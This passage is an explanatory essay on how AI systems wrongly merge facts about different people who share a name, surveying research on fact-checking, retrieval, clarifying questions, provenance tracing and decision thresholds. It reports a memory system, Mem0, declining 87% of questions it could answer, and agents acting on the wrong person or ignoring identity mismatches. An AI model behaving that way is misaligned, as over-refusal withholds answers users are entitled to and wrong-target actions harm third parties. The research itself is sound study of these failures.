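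Suppose a model has drafted a biography of Ada Thornquist that merges the geologist with the bookkeeper. A checking program could then do the following:

1. Split the draft into separate facts.
2. Find a source that supports each fact.
3. Decide which person each source is about.
4. Test whether all the facts fit one person.
5. If they don't, describe each person separately or ask the user which one they mean.

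Here the program should find that the medal comes from a page about a geologist and the conviction from a report about a bookkeeper, although every step can fail.

Splitting a text into separate claims can remove the details that identify its subject. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of a text that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Once the claim stands alone, a page about another Ann Jansson may seem to confirm it. They propose rewriting each claim with just enough detail to identify the person, such as "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

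They tried this on 726 claims from the biographies that Chiang and Lee had collected. A verdict counted as right only if it agreed with the human label and relied on a page about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for the bare facts and 73% to 76% for three ways of adding detail. But the checker rejected only 22% of unsupported claims when they were stated as bare facts, and 39% with the best rewriting.

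Too much detail can make the checker reject a true fact. For example, the rewritten claim might also include Jansson's birth date and club, which a page about the right woman may not mention. Gunjal and Durrett's method also relies on a model to identify shared names. A model that has learned about only one Ada Thornquist would not add details to distinguish her from others with that name.

A source is harder to find when it shares its name with others, even with extra search terms. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, studied 144,523 AI papers whose titles begin with a name for the work, and found that 19.5% share that name with another paper. The name "PRISM" alone belongs to 148 papers. Given a paper's name and three words from its abstract, a keyword search of the titles ranked the right paper first 85.1% of the time for unique names and 59.4% for shared ones.

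The extra words still helped a lot. When Ning and colleagues limited the search to papers with the same name, the three words raised the success rate from 30.8% to 70.6%, and a language model that ranked the titles reached 89.2%. Namesakes on the same topic were harder to tell apart. With two candidates, the keyword search chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 81% when the topics differed.

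The program may also lose the information about whom a passage describes. Retrieval software often cuts pages into sentences, and a sentence like "She received a two-year sentence" doesn't identify anyone on its own. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) proposes having a model identify the subject of each passage in advance and put it before every sentence taken from that passage. If two women are both named Ada Thornquist, the label would have to include more than the name, such as "Ada Thornquist, bookkeeper".

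A language model that checks whether the facts fit one person may overlook a plain conflict. In a retail test in *KC-Bench* (2026), AI agents had to notice when a customer's details did not match the shop's records. They often continued despite a mismatch, even when a customer called Jack Lee gave an email address in the name of Maria Sim. The paper recommends leaving such checks to ordinary software.

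The other failure is more fundamental, because facts about two people may not conflict, as with the medal and the conviction. In record linkage, two compatible facts have a match weight near zero if facts about two strangers would be compatible about as often as facts about one person. The program should therefore require positive evidence that the sources concern the same woman, such as a shared employer, before it joins them.

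### Asking which person the user means

Once a system has found two people, it can describe both, as GPT-4 did with the two Senator Grundys in the test by Lee and colleagues. It can also ask which one the user means, but models rarely do this without prompting. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous. But when asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Models asked even less often when they were given relevant passages. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which are now old.

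In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, in which some steps had several possible answers. A simulated user could supply a clue if asked. The table shows how often the models got past an ambiguous step, averaged over nine models.

| What the model did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
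| Guessed without much searching | 56.5% |
| Searched a lot, then guessed | 51.9% |

The models chose when to ask, so the steps in each row may differ in difficulty, and real users can't always supply a clue. Still, the last row suggests that more searching doesn't settle which person the user has in mind. Tao and colleagues also found that ambiguity between entities was harder for models to detect than factual mistakes in a question, because a second candidate, unlike a mistake, usually doesn't conflict with the search results.

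A system can also check the name before it collects anything. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that gathers a public figure's writings and interviews for an AI agent to use. The tool first uses one web search and one language model call to decide whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person. An unattended run instead stops until someone supplies an identifying detail. This prevents the tool from combining, say, an economist with a basketball coach of the same name, provided the search finds both.

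### Tracing an answer to the training text

If a model answered from memory, there are no retrieved pages to check, but for a few models researchers can search the public training data instead. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose training text runs to 4.6 trillion tokens. The system finds runs of words in an answer that appear verbatim in the training text and keeps the longest and most unusual ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

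A match proves that the words were in the training text. Liu and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. A match is even weaker evidence of who the document is about. The words "convicted of fraud in 2009" could come from a report about anyone, and even a match that includes the name Ada Thornquist could be about either woman. The user has to open the document and read the surrounding text to find out who it describes.

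OLMoTrace also never matches across the end of a sentence. A merge often puts one person's facts in one sentence and another's in the next, so each sentence could match a true document without any sign that the documents concern different people. The tool could still help someone who already suspects a merge. If the documents that match the medal claim are all about a geologist and those that match the conviction claim are all about a bookkeeper, the reader has good reason to doubt the combined biography. Liu and colleagues did not test this use, so it is an inference.

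The lack of a match proves little, because a model can reword what it has learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, each change broke up the matching text, and the true source no longer ranked first.

### Training models to keep track of sources

Developers could instead label the training text, so that a model learns where each fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), using 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people and had an identifier built from their surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained a small model, TinyLlama, on the documents and then taught it to answer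 questions and cite the identifier.

Placing the identifier once at the start or end of a document did not work well. The researchers tested the model on questions about documents they had left out of the citation lessons. It answered 88.8% correctly when the identifier followed every sentence in the training text, compared with 80.9% without identifiers. With the repeated identifiers, the model's first choice of source was right for 47.3% of its correct answers. Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text.

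An early problem in this study resembles a false merge of sources. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence to save time, and the model can then use words from one document while processing the next. Khalifa and colleagues found that this led the model to link identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents, so they blocked the model from using words from one document while processing another.

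They did not measure whether the model merged people, but they did compare its sources for questions about people with the same surname. The top ten sources barely overlapped, so the model was not simply citing any document with that surname. But an identifier for a document that mentions four people can't show which of them a fact is about. The wrong answers might be more informative. In one document, Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and Marleigh Austin works at SpaceX. If the model gave one person the employer of someone else in the same document more often than chance would explain, that would be evidence of merging.

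Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used a simpler label, the name of the website. They put it before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% across ten general tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training on the same text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach the same score.

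Gao and colleagues did not measure merges either. Scrambled website names also worked as labels, which suggests that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This grouping might reduce merges between genres, for instance by separating jokes about Apple's Tim Cook from his biography. It would do less to keep the two Thornquists apart if the same newspaper had written about both. The decoy test in the previous section could measure the effect by comparing a model trained on labelled text with one trained on the same text without labels.

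### Carrying doubt into the answer

All these methods try to find the right link. Statisticians can also avoid committing to a single set of links. Kamat and Gutman describe how an analyst can draw several plausible sets, choosing more probable ones more often, repeat the analysis with each and average the results. The variance of the final estimate is

$$T = \bar{U} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)B,$$

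where *M* is the number of sets, *Ū* is the average variance of the estimates within each set, and *B* is the variance between the estimates from different sets. Suppose five sets of links give slopes of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average is 2.0, *Ū* is 0.01 and *B* is 0.025, so *T* is 0.04. The standard error is therefore 0.2, twice what an analyst would report after choosing any one set.

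Statisticians use this method on databases, but nobody seems to have tried it on a language model's answers. To see how it might work, suppose a user asks about the Ada Thornquist who lived in Leeds in 1995. Both women lived there then, and the other details in the question make it 70% likely that the user means the geologist.

| | Geologist (70%) | Bookkeeper (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Born | 1958 | 1963 |
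| Won a medal | Yes | No |
| Convicted of fraud | No | Yes |

If a system drew 100 possible links, about 70 would lead to the geologist and 30 to the bookkeeper. The system should report two short biographies, giving the geologist's a probability of 70% and the bookkeeper's 30%. Averaging makes sense for a slope, but the average birth year would be 1959.5, which is wrong for both women.

The answer should also keep each woman's facts together. If it lists a 70% chance of a medal and a 30% chance of a conviction as separate facts, a reader might multiply them and conclude that there is a 21% chance of both. The real chance is zero, because neither woman has both.

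If the model estimates these probabilities itself, they may be inaccurate. They also depend on the user meaning one of these two women. If there is a 10% chance that the user means a third Ada Thornquist whom the search missed, the figures fall to 63% and 27%.

### What caution costs

Stricter linking prevents merges by leaving more facts unconnected. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested agents on 60 office tasks, such as "email Alex about the launch" when there was more than one Alex. The agents always chose the right tool, but they acted on the wrong person or record in 24% to 26% of runs. Requiring them to identify the target first eliminated these errors, but they completed fewer tasks because they stopped whenever the target was unclear. The tasks were deliberately confusing, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary office work.

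Agents that remember past conversations face the same choice each time they store a fact. In *DISCERN*, Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues (2026) built a memory for sales agents that never merges similar names when it stores them. It keeps Zephyron Cloud Solutions, with revenue of $5.1 billion, separate from Zephyron Cloud Systems, with $18 million, and decides which one a question is about only when someone asks. A false split can be repaired later, but a merged record may no longer show which revenue belonged to which company. It also helps if people can inspect the decisions, as they can in the GPTKB browser described in *GPTKB 2.0* (2026).

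DISCERN was right on 80% of the questions where an agent should have asked which company the user meant, and none of its eight rivals exceeded 40%, but there were only 15 such questions. On 71 questions designed to catch answers that used facts about a similarly named company, DISCERN scored 81.7%, while an agent that ran repeated searches scored 90.1%. These scores count every kind of wrong answer, so they don't measure how often each system merged companies.

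Another system in the comparison, Mem0, declined to answer 99% of the questions that had no answer in its memory, but it also declined 87% of those that did.

Agents that remember video also have difficulty keeping people apart. *ICM-Bench* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,217 questions about six adults who appear repeatedly in a year of invented clips. The best model answered 74.0% correctly overall, but only 60.3% when the question required a long-term profile of a person. These scores also reflect errors other than merges.

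Asking needless questions is also a problem. Su and Cardie's models labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so a system that asked for clarification every time they did so would annoy its users. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which presents a test of clarifying questions, drops generic biography questions about little-known people because nothing in such a question gives an assistant a reason to ask. It keeps questions about "Bernoulli", a surname that several famous scientists share. This is sensible for measuring whether an assistant asks only when the question gives it a reason to, but it excludes cases like Dick Hanley's, where only the documents reveal that there are two people.

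### Matching the threshold to the harm

A simple formula turns the harm of each mistake into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that two records belong to the same person, *M* the harm of joining them wrongly and *S* the harm of wrongly keeping them apart. Joining them does less harm on average if

$$p > \frac{M}{M+S}.$$

If attributing another person's conviction to someone is 50 times as bad as leaving out a real one, the system should mention a conviction only when it is more than 50/51, or about 98%, sure that the conviction belongs to that person. The answer about the woman in Leeds should therefore not mention fraud when the chance is only 30%. It would be better to ask what she did for a living.

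Suppose a doctor asks about a patient, and a record that might be the patient's lists a severe allergy to penicillin. If missing a real allergy is 50 times as bad as giving a needless warning, the system should warn the doctor whenever the probability that the record is the patient's exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. At a probability of 30%, it should give the warning and explain that the record may belong to someone else.

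It should not merge the two records, though. The other patient's file might also contain a normal test result or a higher dose of a drug, and attaching those to the wrong woman could be as dangerous as missing her allergy. So the threshold has to depend on the fact and how someone will use it. Suresh Babu and Indukuri score agents in a similar way, weighting each wrong action by its risk, so that deleting the wrong calendar entry can count for more than reading the wrong document.
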